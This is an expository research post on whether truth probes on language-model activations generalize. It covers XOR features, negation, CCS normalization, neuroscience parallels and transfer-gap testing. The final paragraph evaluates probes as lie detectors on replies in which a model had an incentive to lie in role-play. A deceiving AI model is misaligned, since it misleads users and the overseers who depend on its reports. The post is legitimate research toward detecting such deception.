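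A probe that read only whether a sentence is negated would score 0.5 on plain statements, since none of them is negated, so Poulis and colleagues can't be quite right that early probes mainly capture negation. In the city statements, t_P tracks whether the city is in the named country, which the model seems to represent first and combine with "not" later. In the early layers, the XOR of truth and negation is represented more strongly than truth, which is faint. Neither feature is algebraically more basic, since a is also the XOR of a⊕b and b.

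In the same experiments, Poulis and colleagues also varied whether the prompt asks for an assessment, a feature that researchers could easily leave constant without noticing. They compared bare statements with the same statements placed after "Is the following correct?". For simple factual statements, the probes trained on the two versions were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy on the other version, but only at some layers.

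Transfer was also poor between tasks of different difficulty. A probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The five-city statements are also longer, so sentence length changed along with difficulty.

Other recent findings on how general the truth direction is are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that failure on negated statements is due more to the model than to the probe, and tests models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to question-answering benchmarks. They also cite Schouten and colleagues, who found that placing a premise before a statement can change whether a probe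 classifies it as true, and Ying and colleagues, who found that transfer depends on whether the truth is empirical, logical or fictional.

These results suggest that truth interacts with many features of the text. But they are only indirect evidence about arbitrary XORs, because negation, premises and questions all affect how a model should handle truth. The transfer from "Alice:" to "Bob:" is closer to the case Marks was worried about, and the probe worked there.

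### Why removing a feature leaves its XORs behind

Removing b from the activations doesn't protect a probe for a from changes in b, because a⊕b can still be readable. In Marks's centring experiment, subtracting the average activation separately for negated and plain inputs made has_not unreadable but left has_alice⊕has_not readable.

In the three-direction model above, with a true half the time for each value of b, centring removes the v component and puts the four cases at these positions:

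| a | b | Position along u | Position along x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −α/2 | −γ/2 |
| 0 | 1 | −α/2 | γ/2 |
| 1 | 0 | α/2 | γ/2 |
| 1 | 1 | α/2 | −γ/2 |

The sign of the position along x gives a⊕b. The two cases where b is true are now at opposite corners of a rectangle, so no line separates them from the other two. After centring, a and a⊕b are linearly readable, but b is laid out as their XOR. The feature a still behaves differently for the two values of b, since a probe trained on the first and third rows keeps the same fraction of its margin on the other two as it did before centring.

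Contrast-consistent search (CCS) had this problem in the Banana and Shed experiment. A useless probe that detects only which answer is attached would also give readings that add up to 1 on the positive and negative versions of a question. CCS therefore *normalizes* the activations first, subtracting the average of the positive versions from each positive version and the average of the negative versions from each negative one. This removes has_true, the feature that represents which answer is attached. Marks initially thought this should also rule out the probe Shah described, but the XOR of has_true and has_banana has its own direction, which the subtraction doesn't remove.

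*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features, not just those involving a word like "Banana", satisfy the condition that CCS uses to recognize knowledge. For example, the XOR of any yes/no feature of a question with "the attached answer is negative" satisfies it. Something else must determine which of these features CCS finds, and the paper concludes that such methods seem to find whichever is most prominent.

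More normalization would not solve this. When CCS works as intended on film reviews, it finds whether the attached answer is correct, which is determined by the XOR of the review's sentiment and the answer. Shah pointed out that removing all XORs with the attached answer would therefore also remove the feature CCS is meant to find.

Shah used the same reasoning to answer Marks's original objection about transfer. He expected an ordinary probe for a, trained with b false, to score close to 100% when b is true, because a is usually more prominent than a⊕b. He expected a score close to 0% if normalization had removed a first. Both expectations are consistent with the margin formula, in which most of the margin remains when γ is well below α, and the fraction kept is −100% when α = 0.

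Marks also doubted that some of the models in the experiments that originally supported CCS were large enough to understand the prompts. A probe could still predict whether a review's attached label is correct by using a feature such as "contains *great*" XOR "contains *positive*", even if the model had no notion of truth. High accuracy on one type of prompt can't rule this out, so a test on reviews that express the same opinions in other words would be more informative.

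### The same question in neuroscience

Neuroscientists studied the same combination of readable XORs and transfer before language model researchers did. Some neurons in the brain have *mixed selectivity*, meaning they respond to several features of a task at once. When a neuron's response to a combination of features isn't the sum of its responses to each one, the response includes an ab term, and a linear readout of many such neurons can give XORs.

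Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. They counted how many two-way groupings of the task's conditions a linear readout could reproduce. The number was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes, mainly because the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses weakened. This links the number of groupings to behaviour, but only as a correlation.

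A representation that makes every combination readable could, in principle, be useless for transfer. If the conditions were at random positions, the shift caused by a when b is true would be unrelated to the shift when b is false. Bernardi and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*. Their monkeys had to work out which of two unmarked contexts they were in, because the correct responses to the same images depended on the context. The researchers trained decoders on some of the conditions and tested them on others, a measure they call *cross-condition generalization performance*.

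Decoders for context transferred to conditions they were not trained on, and linear decoders could also read many other divisions of the conditions, including XOR-like ones. Bernardi and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between the shifts to see how close to parallel they were. In the three-direction model above, that cosine is (α² − γ²)/(α² + γ²). At γ = 0.3α it is 0.83, so the shifts are close enough to parallel for decoders to transfer but different enough for XOR to be readable.

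### Testing a probe before relying on it

Someone who wants a dependable probe for *a* should vary *b* in the training data, with each value of *b* equally common among the true and false cases of *a*. To test whether this was necessary, they can train a second probe with *b* held constant and measure its accuracy on a new value of *b*. The *transfer gap* is the difference between that accuracy and the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on the new value. In the counting tasks of Poulis and colleagues, the gap is 0.82 − 0.57 = 0.25. Comparing 0.57 with a perfect score of 1 would overstate the effect of changing the task, because even a probe trained on the new task makes errors.

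The test should run in both directions, since transfer from b false to b true doesn't guarantee transfer the other way. It should also report AUROC alongside accuracy at the original threshold. If b's direction overlaps with the probe's weights, turning b on shifts every reading by the same amount. A large enough shift puts all the readings on one side of the threshold. Accuracy then falls to 50%, but AUROC remains 1 if true cases still read higher than false ones. A new threshold corrects the shift, but wouldn't help if true cases read lower than false ones. The detection method in *Truth is Universal* handles the shift by adding a second reading, for whether the statement is negated, and fitting the threshold to both.

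Results from one layer may not hold at others. At layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a truth probe is nearly perfect on plain statements but ranks negated statements backwards, placing false ones above true ones. A researcher who tested only plain statements would miss this failure.

The best available way to estimate the transfer gap for features nobody has thought of is to measure it for known ones. A researcher can hold each known feature constant in turn, train a probe, and measure the gap. If the gap is small for 20 varied features, it is more likely to be small for an unknown one, though the features a researcher can name may not be typical of the rest.

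It also helps to keep a final test set from a very different source. *Truth is Universal* compares its method with ordinary logistic regression, both trained on plain and negated factual statements. On unseen topics, its method was 94% accurate and logistic regression was 95% accurate. On 104 replies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave in role-playing scenarios, some of which included an incentive to lie, the accuracies were 94% for its method and 79% for logistic regression.
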